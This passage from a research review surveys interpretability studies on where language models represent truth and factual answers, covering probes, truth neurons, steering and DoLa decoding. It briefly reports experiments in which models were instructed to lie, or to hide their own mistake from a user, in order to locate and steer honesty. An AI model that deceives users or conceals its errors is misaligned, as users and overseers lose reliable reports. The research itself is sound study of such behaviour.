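Only three groups of states had much effect. The first was at the name of the city and probably represented the city itself. The second was at the end of the statement, on its last word and the full stop. The third was at the end of the prompt, where the output head already decoded words such as "true", so it held the model's answer. Because a full stop has little meaning of its own, Marks and Tegmark supposed that the model used the second group to store a summary of the statement, including whether it was true. They used the deepest state in this group, in layer 15 of 40, for the rest of their study, and got similar results from the early-middle to the late-middle layers.

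When Marks and Tegmark plotted these states along the two directions in which they varied most, the true and false statements formed separate clusters. The clusters were absent in the early layers and appeared quickly in the early-middle ones, though they appeared later for statements that joined two claims with "and". In the early layers, the direction from false to true for "is in" statements was the opposite of the direction for "is not in" statements. The two directions then became perpendicular, and they lined up only in later layers. Marks and Tegmark interpret this to mean that the model first represents something like how closely two things are associated, as Paris and France are, and only later something closer to truth.

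Probes trained on these states carried over to new topics. In the 13B and 70B models, probes trained only on comparisons of numbers correctly classified more than 95 per cent of the statements about Spanish words. To check whether the probes were just detecting likely text, Marks and Tegmark trained other probes to tell probable from improbable text. Those probes did worse than chance on some sets, especially where true statements tend to be improbable. For example, after "The city of Paris is not in", LLaMA-2-70B gives "France" a higher probability than any other country. This rules out the simplest alternative explanation, but the original probes could still be detecting something other than truth, such as what people commonly believe.

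They then tested whether the directions affected the model's output. They added the truth direction to the states at the end of false statements about Spanish words and measured how much of the difference between false and true statements this made up:

effect = (*D*shifted − *D*false) / (*D*true − *D*false)

*D* is the average of *p*(TRUE) − *p*(FALSE). Suppose it is −0.6 for false statements and 0.6 for true ones, and the shift raises the false ones to 0.42. The shift then closes 1.02 of the 1.2 gap, an effect of 0.85. LLaMA-2-13B showed an effect of this size when the direction was the mean difference between true and false statements about cities, including negated ones. Subtracting the direction from true statements had an effect of 0.97. A direction from logistic regression, a standard way to train probes, had effects of only 0.33 and 0.52, although it classified the statements about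 as accurately. As with ITI, the difference between averages had a larger effect than the probe's direction.

Some of the effect of the truth direction may come from plausibility. In a control, the mean difference between probable and improbable text, which was a poor guide to truth, still had effects of 0.70 and 0.54. Marks and Tegmark suspect that this is because true statements about Spanish words are also much more probable than false ones, with a correlation of 0.95. The experiment also changed the model's judgement of a statement in the prompt, which is a different task from answering a question.

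### Probes and neurons in newer models

In *How Context Shapes Truth*, Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026) measured closer to the moment of answering, reading the residual stream at the answer position before the model had written anything. They told four models either to support or to refute each statement, so that each model wrote one true and one false response to it. The statements covered disputed borders, politics, science, film plots, corporate lobbying and general knowledge.

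Probe accuracy was low in the early layers and peaked in the middle ones in all four models (Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-Nemo-12B, Qwen3-4B and SmolLM3-3B). This supports the middle-layer view, since the probes could not rely on the wording of a finished answer. But the models had been told which side to take. The results therefore show that a model following an instruction represents whether the response it is about to write will be true, but not that it does so when it makes an unintended mistake.

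The team also compared each model's truth direction with and without a relevant passage in the prompt. In the early layers, the two directions were almost perpendicular, so the direction separating true from false there depended heavily on the prompt. The two were most alike near layer 15 in Llama and Mistral, and between layers 20 and 25 in the two smaller models, which is somewhat past the halfway point of their 36 layers.

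Pushing the states along the mean-difference direction reversed the models' responses in nearly every case, except in Qwen, where the rate ranged from 11 to 100 per cent depending on the data. The most effective layers were between 12 and 19. Layer 12 was the lowest of these in three models of different depths, so it may be where the search began. Adarsh and colleagues counted a switch in either direction as a success, so this experiment shows that the responses can be controlled, not that they became more truthful.

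Evidence from single neurons also points to the middle layers. In *Truth Neurons*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) used the two-option version of TruthfulQA. They estimated each neuron's contribution to the probability of the correct option by moving its activation from a baseline to its actual value in 20 small steps and adding up the effects. They did the same for the wrong option and kept the neurons that consistently favoured the correct one. To avoid circular reasoning, they selected candidate neurons on half of the questions and tested them statistically on the other half.

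They then set these neurons to zero. In Llama-3.1-8B, silencing just 37 neurons reduced accuracy from 62.2 to 43.3 per cent, while silencing 37 random ones left it at 62.1. The reduced score is below the 50 per cent expected from guessing, so the model now tended to prefer the false answer. The other five models also lost accuracy, although OLMo-2-7B lost little more than a percentage point despite having 655 such neurons. In all six, the neurons were concentrated in the middle layers, but a second, smaller group appeared in the later ones, which fits poorly with the view that truthfulness sits only in the middle.

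The neurons may also do more than represent truth. Silencing them reduced Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on TriviaQA from 70.2 to 62.4 per cent, which the team takes as evidence that they represent truth in general. But in OLMo-2-7B, accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell from 50.8 to 28.1 per cent, close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing. A model could also get that score because it can no longer follow the exam's format.

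Research on deliberate lying points to slightly later layers. In *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025), researchers told Qwen2.5-7B to lie, then disabled parts of it five layers at a time to see when the lying stopped. They place lying in layers 13 to 23 of 28, later than in Llama, although a figure caption gives layers 10 to 20. Very few attention heads were responsible. The researchers name one in each of layers 11, 13 and 15, which have 84 heads in total.

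### Steering current open models

ITI did not transfer well to later models. Zhan, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *REAL* that it lowered the MC1 score of Llama-3.1-8B from 38.6 to 36.7 per cent and that of the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B from 40.2 to 24.5 per cent. They suggest this is because, in the newer design, groups of attention heads share part of their computation.

Their own method keeps ITI's mean-difference vectors but chooses different heads. Instead of a linear probe, it trains a small network on each head that compresses the head's output into a short sequence of codes, and ranks the head by how well the codes distinguish true from false answers. With these heads, the same kind of steering raised MC1 to 42.1 per cent in Llama and 44.4 in Qwen. In Qwen's written answers, as judged by GPT-5-mini, the share that were truthful rose from 76.1 to 80.6 per cent and the share that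 were informative from 22.7 to 39.8. So steering still worked in the newer models, but ITI's linear probes had been a poor way to choose the heads.

Zhan and colleagues report that the best attention head in Llama-2-7B was in layer 11 and the worst in layer 30. They also steered whole layers of Llama-3-8B on questions where a passage in the prompt contradicted what the model had learned in training. Steering the useful layers, which were layer 5 and layers 11 to 16, raised the share of answers that matched the model's memory from 26.6 to 49.3 per cent. Steering towards the passage instead raised the share that matched it from 42.7 to 80.2 per cent. The steering changed which source the model relied on, and either source can be wrong.

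The middle layers also did best in diffusion language models, which start with a blank answer and fill it in over several passes. On each pass they draft all the missing words and keep the ones predicted with the most confidence. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TRACESTEER*, trained a small module that uses the previous draft to adjust the states at one layer. At layer 16 of LLaDA-8B, it raised the share of truthful answers on TruthfulQA from 49.2 to 57.4 per cent. At layer 8 it lowered the share to 29.5 per cent, and at layer 24 to 46.7. Layer 16 was also the best of the three in Dream-7B. A truth signal about a drafted answer could in principle help correct it, because the model can still replace the words it has not yet kept.

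For much larger models, the closest evidence is about honesty. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) told Llama-3.3-70B that it had made a specific mistake, such as missing a security flaw in a code review, and instructed it to hide this from the user. Steering towards honesty worked best around layer 26 of 80. The model had the relevant fact in its prompt, so this test measures disclosure rather than recall.

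The table compares the locations as fractions of each model's depth. Some teams number layers from 0 and others from 1, so the depths are approximate.

| Source | Model | What was located | Layer | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | LLaMA-7B | Best probe on one head | 14 of 32 | 0.44 |
| Marks and Tegmark | LLaMA-2-13B | Truth of a finished statement | 15 of 40 | 0.38 |
| Adarsh and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | Best layers for reversing a response | 12–15 of 32 | 0.38–0.47 |
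| Adarsh and colleagues | SmolLM3-3B | Best layers for reversing a response | 18–19 of 36 | 0.50–0.53 |
| Zhan and colleagues | Llama-2-7B | Best head for truthfulness | 11 of 32 | 0.34 |
| Zhang, Wang and colleagues | LLaDA-8B | Best of three layers for steering | 16 of 32 | 0.50 |
| Herbster and colleagues | Llama-3.3-70B | Best layer for steering honesty | 26 of 80 | 0.33 |
| *Can LLMs Lie?* | Qwen2.5-7B | Layers needed for lying | 13–23 of 28 | 0.46–0.82 |

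Apart from those on lying, these results fall between a third and just over half of the way through the model. The agreement is striking given how much the models, data and methods differ. But the steering results are weaker evidence than they look, because the same layers are good for steering many other things. Herbster and colleagues found that compassion was easiest to steer at layer 29, three layers above honesty. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) uses layer 16 to control how much Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B make things up, and also uses layer 16 of Mistral-7B to get answers in Arabic or in JSON, a data format. A change in the middle layers may work well simply because the model has already processed the prompt and still has many layers left to act on the change. Successful steering there shows that a truth direction can influence the answer, but it is only weak evidence that those layers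 have a special connection to truth.

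## The case that answers are formed in stages

On a third view, a model answers a question in several steps, at different layers and at different words of the prompt. This would mean that a fact doesn't take effect at a single depth, which the late-layer and middle-layer views both assume it does. The model has to retrieve what it has learned about the subject, identify which fact the question is about, and bring that fact to the answer position, where it still has to become more probable than the alternatives. If this is right, two teams can both be correct when one finds an answer halfway through a model and the other sees the same answer gain probability near the end.

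### How a model retrieves a fact

The first step happens well before the answer position. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, gave the largest GPT-2 prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which should continue with "Seattle". They ran each prompt three times: once normally, once with random noise added to the vectors for "The Space Needle", and once with the noise but with a single state restored to its normal value. The effect of that state is the probability it brings back:

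effect = *p*(Seattle) with noise and one state restored − *p*(Seattle) with noise

Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the state at the last token of the subject in layer 15 of 48 recovered 8.7 of these points. Most of this came from the feed-forward blocks, whose contribution at that token peaked at 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Restoring states at the end of the prompt also had a strong effect, but only in the last layers.

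Meng and colleagues proposed that middle feed-forward blocks recall the subject's properties, and that attention in higher layers then copies the result to the end of the prompt. They left the copying step as a hypothesis, but supported the recall step by rewriting the weights of one feed-forward block so that the model gave a new, false answer about a subject. The new answer carried over best to reworded prompts when they made the edit at the subject's last token and in the middle layers, with a peak at layer 18.

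Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, tested whether answers form in stages by blocking the answer position from attending to certain words in a given range of layers, so that no information could pass directly between them there. In GPT-2 and GPT-J, blocking attention to the subject in the middle to upper layers lowered the probability of the model's answer by up to 60 per cent. Blocking attention to the other words, which express the relation (such as "capital of"), lowered it by 35 to 45 per cent, at earlier layers. The answer position therefore takes in the relation before the subject.

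By then the state at the subject's last token holds far more than the one fact the question needs. When the team read this state through GPT-2's output head at layer 40, "Iron Man" gave tokens such as "Marvel", "armor" and "Stark". Close to half of the top 50 tokens were words that appear in Wikipedia text about the subject. Removing the updates from ten consecutive early feed-forward blocks cut this share by about 88 per cent, while removing attention updates cut it by less than 30. The right answer was usually not prominent at the subject, with an average rank of about 1,000 in the vocabulary. Attention then extracted it, and in 68.2 per cent of the prompts the model's eventual answer was the top token in at least one layer's attention update to the answer position.

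For the prompt about Washington State, this would mean that the early layers retrieve Olympia along with Seattle and many other associations, and a later step selects the capital. But Geva and colleagues read these states with the logit lens, which they acknowledge is only approximate, especially in early layers. They also studied only prompts that the models answered correctly, so their circuit describes successful recall.

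Researchers disagree about which component turns a subject into an answer. Lv, Chen and Zhang (2024), in *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models*, gave GPT-2 small prompts about capitals and found that the country's name became visible at the answer position in layer 9 and the capital overtook it in layer 10. They conclude that attention brings the country's name to that position and a feed-forward block converts it into the capital, although one of the attention heads could also do part of the conversion. Both routes may operate at once. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) describes recent work as showing several mechanisms whose contributions add up.

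The early part of the circuit also varies between model families. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) confirmed the role of early feed-forward blocks in GPT and LLaMA models, but found that early attention mattered more in Qwen models and a DeepSeek model built on Qwen. One of their tests did not show this difference, and they attribute this to the test's inability to suppress attention fully.

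In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) measured how many layers need to update the state at the subject's position for the model to answer correctly. They froze that state after a given layer, passed it unchanged to every later layer, and looked for the earliest layer at which the model still answered correctly. On average this was layer 4.6 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B and layer 8.0 of 36 in Qwen3-8B. No single layer supplied the fact, and the shortest sets of layers they found that could do so had about six members in Llama and eight in Qwen, counting the input embedding. For roughly 80 per cent of the facts, a second, deeper set also worked. Hochman and colleagues call the idea that facts sit in specific feed-forward layers simplistic and misleading. They don't know whether a model uses the backup layers without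 intervention.

When the subject is frozen, every later layer still runs at the answer position, and those layers may do part of the retrieval, as Lv and colleagues think they do in GPT-2. The experiment therefore doesn't show that Llama has retrieved Olympia by layer 5.

### The relation takes control before the answer

*Relation Before Entity* (Agarwal, 2026) tests the order more directly by copying states between prompts in four newer models. For example, when a model is about to name the capital of France, its state at the answer position is replaced with one from a prompt about the language of Japan. An output of "Paris" would mean that the copied state had no control over the answer, while "Japanese" would mean that it carried a finished answer. In the middle layers, the usual result was "French". The copied state had changed the question from capital to language, and the model then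 answered it for the country in its own prompt. At the layer where this effect peaked, it occurred in 79 to 86 per cent of cases, while the model gave the other prompt's answer in at most 11 per cent.

Agarwal took each kind of control to begin at the first of two consecutive tested layers where copying worked in more than 40 per cent of cases. In Llama-3-8B, control of the relation began at layer 10 and control of the specific answer at layer 20. The relation came first in all four models, by 10 to 16 layers. Varying the threshold from 20 to 50 per cent in Llama-3-8B moves the starting layer between 4 and 14 for the relation but only between 18 and 20 for the answer, so control of the relation seems to develop gradually and control of the answer quite suddenly.

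Copying the model's internal state at the country's name changed the answer in 90 to 100 per cent of cases in the early and middle layers, but in only 2 to 4 per cent in the late layers. Copying the state at the answer position, between prompts with the same relation, worked in about 2.4 per cent of cases in the early layers and in 88 to 97 per cent in the late ones. In Llama-3-8B, copying at the answer position became more effective than copying at the country's name around layers 20 to 22.

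Agarwal describes this as "delayed routing, not delayed knowledge". The claim about routing is well supported, since changing the state for the country's name in a late layer has almost no effect, so the information needed for the answer must already have reached the answer position. It is less certain that the knowledge is there early. Replacing the state for "France" with the one for "Japan" in the first layer is much like typing a different country, so it would change the answer even if the model hadn't yet looked up either capital. The prompts were also short and simple, and they covered patterns such as past tenses and plurals as well as facts.

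### The layer where the answer becomes readable

In *The Shape of Wisdom*, Rana (2026) measured, without using the output vocabulary, when the answer appears inside the model. Rana asked four models 2,256 factual questions from Wikidata, each in up to three wordings. Only 62 answers were possible (24 countries, 16 cities, 12 languages and 10 sports), so many questions shared an answer. Argentina, for example, could be the answer to a question about a person's citizenship, a town's location or a film's origin.

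For each answer and layer, Rana averaged the states at the answer position over all questions to which the model gave that answer:

*c*ₐ = average of *h* over the questions answered with *a*

This average is the answer's centroid. Rana computed the centroids from questions about half of the subjects and tested them on questions about the other half. Readability is the share of test questions whose state is closer to the centroid of the model's answer than to the centroid of any other answer of the same kind. A few dimensions of the residual stream have such large values that they would dominate the distances, so Rana first reduced the states to their 128 main directions of variation and rescaled these to count equally.

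In every model, readability jumped within a single layer. It would have climbed steadily if the layers gradually built up the answer. The onset layer is the first one at which readability is at least halfway from chance to its peak. The last column below covers a separate experiment, in which Rana moved the states of wrongly answered questions.

| Model | Onset layer | Onset depth | Readability one layer earlier | Readability at onset | Peak readability | Errors corrected by a move at 90% depth |
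|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15 of 32 | 47% | 32% | 71% | 94% | 97% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20 of 28 | 71% | 28% | 67% | 92% | 94% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 26 of 42 | 62% | 35% | 83% | 92% | 97% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 of 16 | 62% | 35% | 74% | 86% | 83% |

When the answers were shuffled among questions of the same kind, readability was only 6 to 8 per cent, and a classifier that used only the question's spelling reached 11 to 18 per cent. So there is some information about the answer before the onset, perhaps because the model has already picked up associations with the subject's name, but the amount does not grow as the onset approaches.

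*The Hard Decision Layer* (2026) also identifies a single layer of commitment, defined as the one where the average rank of the model's eventual choice improves most. Every model has such a layer, even one that improves by similar amounts throughout, so finding it does not by itself show that the decision is sudden. A rise of 39 to 48 points in one layer is much stronger evidence, but for sports the rise was only 7 to 19 points. Rana also found that the original, unscaled states kept gathering around their centroids for about ten layers after the onset.

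The centroids track the answer a model gives, whether or not it is true, so they are a different kind of signal from Marks and Tegmark's truth directions. If a model wrongly assigns an Argentine to Chile, its state for that question lies near its states for other questions it answered "Chile". When two models disagreed about a question, each model's state was closer to the centroid for its own answer in 66 to 88 per cent of cases. At 90 per cent depth, centroids built from the true answers identified the true answer for 61 to 75 per cent of questions, while the ordinary centroids identified the given answer for 86 to 94 per cent.

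The centroids also do not depend much on how the question is asked. In Llama-3.1-8B, centroids from one type of question identified the answers to other types 91 per cent of the time, and readability stayed at 94 per cent after Rana removed the directions that the output head uses for the words in the answers. The centroid could still represent a particular word the model is preparing to output, stored along other directions, and Rana says the tests cannot exclude this.

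### Moving a state from one answer to another

To find out whether the model uses these positions, Rana took 121 to 233 wrongly answered questions per model and moved each state from the centroid of the wrong answer towards that of the right one:

*h*′ = *h* + (*c*right − *c*given)

For the Argentine assigned to Chile, this subtracts the average state for Chile and adds the average state for Argentina. Before the onset, these moves corrected 0 to 1 per cent of the errors. After it, they corrected more errors the later they were applied, with 83 to 97 per cent corrected at 90 per cent depth. Random moves of the same length changed the reply fairly often but produced the right answer in only 2 to 4 per cent of cases. Moves towards a third, randomly chosen answer worked nearly as well as moves towards the right one, so the moves control which answer the model gives and have no special connection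 to truth.

Early moves were much shorter than late ones because the centroids are farther apart in deeper layers. Rana checked whether this explained why early moves corrected fewer errors. Just before the onset, moves of 5 to 8 per cent of the state's length corrected 0 to 1 per cent of errors. Moves of about the same size corrected 4 to 16 per cent at the first depth tested at or after the onset. In the smallest model, even moves of 44 per cent of the state's length corrected no more errors than random moves when made before the onset, while a move of 17 per cent at the onset layer corrected 36 per cent.

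The high success rates at 90 per cent depth may show only that the move writes the new answer into the output, since by then it amounts to 42 to 49 per cent of the state's length and few layers remain. Rana makes this point and relies more on the change at the onset and on the failure of random moves. Those comparisons suggest that the later layers read the answer from roughly where the centroids lie.

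Rana suggests, but did not test, that early moves fail because the answer reaches the answer position only at the onset and then overrides whatever was there. Agarwal's results fit this explanation well. Early on, even replacing the entire state at the answer position rarely changed the specific answer, because the original country was still available at its own position, where the model could read it later.

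Some errors were near misses, in which the model answered the open question wrongly but chose the right option in at least three of four orderings of a multiple-choice version. Near misses made up 60 per cent of the errors in Llama-3.1-8B and 6 per cent in the smallest model. At the onset layer, the right answer's centroid was typically the nearest or second nearest to the state in a near miss, and between fourth and eighth nearest in other errors. This ranking separated the two groups about as well as the model's final probabilities did, and better than its confidence in its reply. If the Seattle error is a near miss, Olympia is already a close second at the onset layer.

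### When a question has several answers

Asking for a list makes the steps easier to tell apart, because the model has to recall several answers and avoid repeating any. In *Promote, Suppress, Iterate*, Yan and Jia (2025) asked Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B for three cities in a country, three songs by an artist or three films with an actor. They separately passed the updates from attention and from the feed-forward blocks through the output head.

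In the middle layers, attention mainly raised the logit of the subject's own name at the answer position. From the middle layers onwards, the feed-forward blocks raised the logits of all three answers, including those already listed. From about layer 28 of 32, attention lowered the logits of the answers already listed, and the feed-forward blocks lowered them further. For instance, after writing "Beijing", a model listing Chinese cities would raise the logits of Beijing, Shanghai and Guangzhou, then lower Beijing's.

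A true answer can therefore lose probability in the late layers for a good reason, so a drop there does not by itself show that the model is starting to favor a false answer. Whether late layers also override true answers that the model has not yet given is a separate question.

Only part of the evidence for this sequence comes from interventions. When Yan and Jia added noise to the subject or to earlier answers and then restored selected components, the probability of the next answer rose by up to about 55 percentage points, so the model depends on both. Blocking attention to these words also changed what the feed-forward blocks promoted. But Yan and Jia used the logit lens to find the layers at which answers rise and fall. They analysed only lists in which all three answers were right, which excluded 85 to 90 per cent of the song and film lists.

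### How depth varies with the word

Even within one answer, some tokens take far more layers to predict than others. Gupta and colleagues used the tuned lens to find the first layer at which the model's eventual prediction ranked highest. Words like "the" reached the top rank around layer 5 in both Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3 8B, and nouns, verbs and adjectives reached it closer to layer 20. When a correct answer was two or three tokens long, its first token reached the top rank at about layer 25, later than a one-token answer did.

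The later tokens of an answer are much easier to predict. For three-token answers in Pythia, the first token reached the top rank around layer 27, the second around layer 20 and the third around layer 12. In "New York City", "New" rules out nearly every other city, and "City" is easy to predict from the words before it. The pattern was less clear when the models recalled a wrong fact. In those cases, longer answers did not take more layers than short ones.

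Gupta and colleagues call the process "Guess-then-Refine". At Pythia's first layer, the lens's top guess was one of the ten most frequent tokens more than 75 per cent of the time, compared with about a third of the model's final predictions. Around 80 per cent of these frequent-word guesses had changed by the last layer. To check whether the lens was just biased towards common words, the team trained a version in which "the" counted a thousandth as much, and "the" was still the second most common early guess.

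Calling these early readings "guesses" may still overstate what they show. When a state holds little information about the next word, the lens can best match the final output by favouring common words. The readings are good evidence that early states hold little of this information, but they do not establish that the model itself first predicts "the" and later replaces it.

On questions with fixed options, the lens showed Pythia finding the possible answers before choosing one. The valid options usually ranked highest by the middle of the network. On exam questions, the top-ranked option then kept switching between the letters. When Pythia had to label a review as positive or negative, "positive" stayed ahead on average until the last layer. Gupta and colleagues confirmed the early step with a patching experiment, in which states from one task changed the answer format of another. The evidence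 for the later switching comes only from the lens.

### One question from start to finish

Most of these studies include Llama 3 models with 8 billion parameters, so their results can be used to sketch how such a model would handle "The capital of Washington State is". The layer numbers are averages from other prompts and from slightly different versions of the model, and no study has followed a single fact through every step.

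| Step | Position | Layer (of 32) | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model gathers what it needs about Washington State | "State" | Up to about 5 | Intervention: Hochman and colleagues froze the subject's state |
| "Capital of" takes control | "is" | About 10 | Intervention: Agarwal copied states between prompts |
| The coming answer becomes readable | "is" | 15 | Measurement, with weak control from this point: Rana |
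| The specific answer takes control | "is" | About 20 | Intervention: Agarwal |
| A one-token answer ranks first | "is" | About 20 | Tuned lens: Gupta and colleagues |
| Later layers adjust the competing tokens | "is" | 20 to 31 | Mostly lenses: Gupta and colleagues, Yan and Jia |

The order of the middle steps is the best-established part, because blocking attention in older models and copying states in newer ones gave the same result. What each step contains is less certain. In this prompt, "capital" comes before "Washington State", so the model could pick out Olympia at "State" and pass on a finished answer, or it could pass on several associations and choose among them at "is". The interventions at the subject's position are compatible with both possibilities.

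The gap between layers 15 and 20 may only reflect differences between the prompts and models, but Rana found that, within single models, moves kept getting more effective after the onset. The answer seems to be readable for several layers before it fully controls the output, which would explain how a team using centroids and a team using the output head can find the same answer at different layers.

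On the staged account, the results behind the two older views concern different moments, since Marks and Tegmark studied the end of a finished statement and Chuang and colleagues studied the choice of the next word. Information about Olympia as the capital of Washington State can reach the answer position in the middle layers while the model still scores Seattle higher, and the dozen or more layers that remain can change the gap. The staged account allows the gap to move either way, so it cannot by itself explain why favouring words that gain probability in the late layers should make answers more truthful.

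## Does layer contrast work for the reason it gives?

The late divergences that Chuang and colleagues measured do not show which answer is gaining, and *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) reports that the margin surges in late layers even when a model is confidently wrong. The claim that late layers usually favour the truth therefore depends on DoLa's benchmark scores, which support it only if they rose because true answers gained more in those layers than false ones did.

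Rearranging DoLa's formula shows when it can correct an answer. For any two tokens that pass the plausibility threshold,

new margin = final margin − premature margin

In the invented example, Seattle leads Olympia by 0.36 in the final layer and by 2.20 in the premature layer. Subtracting the second margin from the first puts Olympia ahead by 1.84, which gives the 86 per cent computed earlier. DoLa therefore corrects a wrong answer only if that answer's lead is larger in the premature layer than in the final layer. If the premature layer scores the two cities equally, the subtraction doesn't change the margin and Seattle stays ahead.

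### DoLa's own ablations

In an ablation, researchers replace or remove part of a method and measure how much the score changes. Chuang and colleagues replaced the premature layer with the word embedding, the state of the residual stream before any layer has run. At the answer position, this is just the vector for the last word of the prompt. In "The capital of Washington State is", that word is "is", so the vector carries no information about Washington. Passing it through the output head gives at best a rough guess at which words tend to follow "is". The table shows MC2 scores on TruthfulQA, in per cent.

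| Model | Ordinary decoding | Contrast with the word embedding | Full DoLa |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 40.6 | 61.7 | 63.8 |
| LLaMA-13B | 43.3 | 62.3 | 64.9 |
| LLaMA-33B | 49.5 | 61.1 | 62.3 |
| LLaMA-65B | 46.9 | 63.6 | 64.6 |

On LLaMA-7B, contrasting with a vector that contained no information about the question produced 21.1 of the 23.2 points gained. If DoLa worked by removing an early preference for plausible but false answers, this replacement should have eliminated most of the gain. The choice of layer mattered more for MC3, where full DoLa scored 2 to 5 points higher, but Chuang and colleagues also used MC3 to choose the layers.

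A second ablation concerns the final softmax, which turns the contrast scores back into probabilities. Chuang and colleagues left it out only for the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, because the results were better without it. Removing it raised LLaMA-7B's MC2 from 52.2 to 63.8 per cent, so half of the published gain came from a change in how they computed the score. MC1 barely changed, rising from 31.9 to 32.2 per cent.

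Other tests support the idea that the late layers matter. When Chuang and colleagues used one fixed premature layer for every token, the best choice was layer 30 of 32 in LLaMA-7B and layer 38 of 40 in LLaMA-13B, so the contrast covered only the last two layers. MC2 rose to 68.3 per cent in LLaMA-7B, above full DoLa, and was 66.9 per cent in LLaMA-13B. In the larger models, however, the best layer differed widely between the two halves of the validation data (36 and 72 in LLaMA-65B), and MC1 fell below its score under ordinary decoding.

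On FACTOR, choosing the premature layer at random did worse than ordinary decoding by up to 8 points in the three larger models, though it did better by 1 to 2 points in LLaMA-7B. Chuang and colleagues take the losses as evidence that their selection rule is essential. But random choice also adds noise, because the same word can get different scores in different candidate sentences.

Chuang and colleagues found that upper premature layers worked best on TruthfulQA and lower ones on FACTOR and GSM8K. MPT-7B, the one other large model they tried, followed the same pattern. They attribute the difference to text length, and also suggest that subtracting lower layers helps on reasoning tasks because those layers cannot reason. But in Sakai and colleagues' retest, DoLa did best with lower layers on both TruthfulQA and FACTOR in Mistral-7B. In Llama-3.1-8B the original pattern was reversed, with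 lower layers best on TruthfulQA and upper ones on FACTOR, which text length cannot explain.

DoLa also lowered the accuracy of a small model, GPT-2 Medium, from 41.0 to 22.2 per cent on FACTOR's news passages and from 31.6 to 20.9 per cent on its Wikipedia passages. Chuang and colleagues suggest that small models know too few facts for their layers to differ usefully. This could explain why DoLa did not help, but not why accuracy fell below the 25 per cent expected from guessing.

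### What happens when the early prediction is flat

Yu, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *PruneCD*, measured how much information there is in the predictions DoLa subtracts. They ran 1,000 TriviaQA prompts through Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and computed the entropy of each prediction:

*H* = −Σ *q*(*x*) log *q*(*x*)

The average entropy was 11.75 for the premature layer and 1.37 for the full model. The highest possible entropy for this model's vocabulary of 128,256 tokens is 11.76. The premature layer's prediction was therefore about as uncertain as an even spread over 127,000 tokens, and the full model's as an even spread over about four. Their lists of top 25 tokens shared only 0.43 tokens on average.

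Yu and colleagues also found that on TruthfulQA, DoLa always picked the lowest layer available, which was layer 16 when choosing from the upper half of the model and layer 0 when choosing from the lower half. This happens because DoLa selects the layer whose prediction differs most from the final one. The final prediction is usually concentrated on a few tokens, so the selected layer tends to be the one with the flattest prediction. Chuang and colleagues intended the rule to find the point just before a fact enters the prediction, but in this model it selects the layer with the least developed prediction.

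The effect of a flat prediction follows from DoLa's formula. What comes next is a derivation, not an experimental result. Let *V* be the size of the vocabulary, and suppose that the premature layer gives every token the same probability, 1/*V*. The score of each token is then

score(*x*) = log[*p*(*x*) / (1/*V*)] = log *p*(*x*) + log *V*

Every token gains the same constant, so their ranking stays the same. The softmax cancels the constant and returns the model's original probabilities, rescaled if the threshold has removed some tokens.

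The predictions Yu and colleagues measured were not perfectly flat. If their logits follow a normal distribution, an entropy 0.012 below the maximum corresponds to a typical difference of about 0.2 between two tokens' logits. Subtracting a difference that small would change only very close decisions, so Seattle would usually keep its lead of 0.36.

Leaving out the softmax means that the constant no longer cancels. The multiple-choice scores add up the token scores of a whole answer, so an answer of *n* tokens gets

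total = Σ log *p*(*x*ᵢ) + *n* log *V*

The original LLaMA has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so log *V* is about 10.4. Each extra token raises the total unless the model gives it a probability below 1 in 32,000. Suppose a false answer has four tokens with a probability of 0.5 each, and a true answer has eight tokens with a probability of 0.2 each. Their ordinary log-probabilities are −2.8 and −12.9, so the false answer scores higher. Adding log *V* for each token changes the totals to 38.7 and 70.1, so the true answer now scores higher, but only because it is longer, and it would do so even if it were false.

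This derivation assumes every token passes the threshold. When the threshold is on, Chuang and colleagues give any token that fails it a score of −1,000, which outweighs everything else in the sum.

### Ten models with recomputed scores

Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, identified this length bias and tested DoLa on ten models from seven families with the softmax restored. They searched over four ranges of premature layers and six thresholds, and reported the best combination for each model. They also computed DoLa's scores without the softmax and ran a control that used no premature layer. For the control, they shifted the final layer's logits so that the smallest was zero, added 20 to each (the value that raised the scores most), and summed them over the answer. The table shows MC2 on TruthfulQA in per cent.

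| Model | Ordinary decoding | DoLa with softmax | DoLa without softmax | No contrast, 20 added to each logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 40.6 | 52.0 | 61.8 | 61.5 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 37.2 | 52.5 | 59.7 | 58.3 |
| Llama 2 7B | 43.4 | 43.9 | 62.4 | 61.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 48.8 | 48.8 | 63.4 | 64.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 48.1 | 48.2 | 62.8 | 64.3 |
| OLMo-7B | 39.6 | 39.5 | 61.2 | 51.9 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 58 | 50.7 | 64.7 | 66.2 |
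| Llama 2 70B | 52.4 | 53.7 | 47.5 | 61.8 |
| Llama 3 70B | 58.2 | 55.8 | 64.8 | 64.8 |
| Qwen 2 72B | 62.6 | 46.0 | 57.0 | 68.0 |

The ordinary score for Qwen 2 7B comes from the paper's main results. The appendix gives 49.4, but that figure and the two beside it exactly match one set of DoLa's scores, so they were probably copied by mistake. For the 70B Llama models, the main results and the appendix differ by about two points, which does not affect the comparison.

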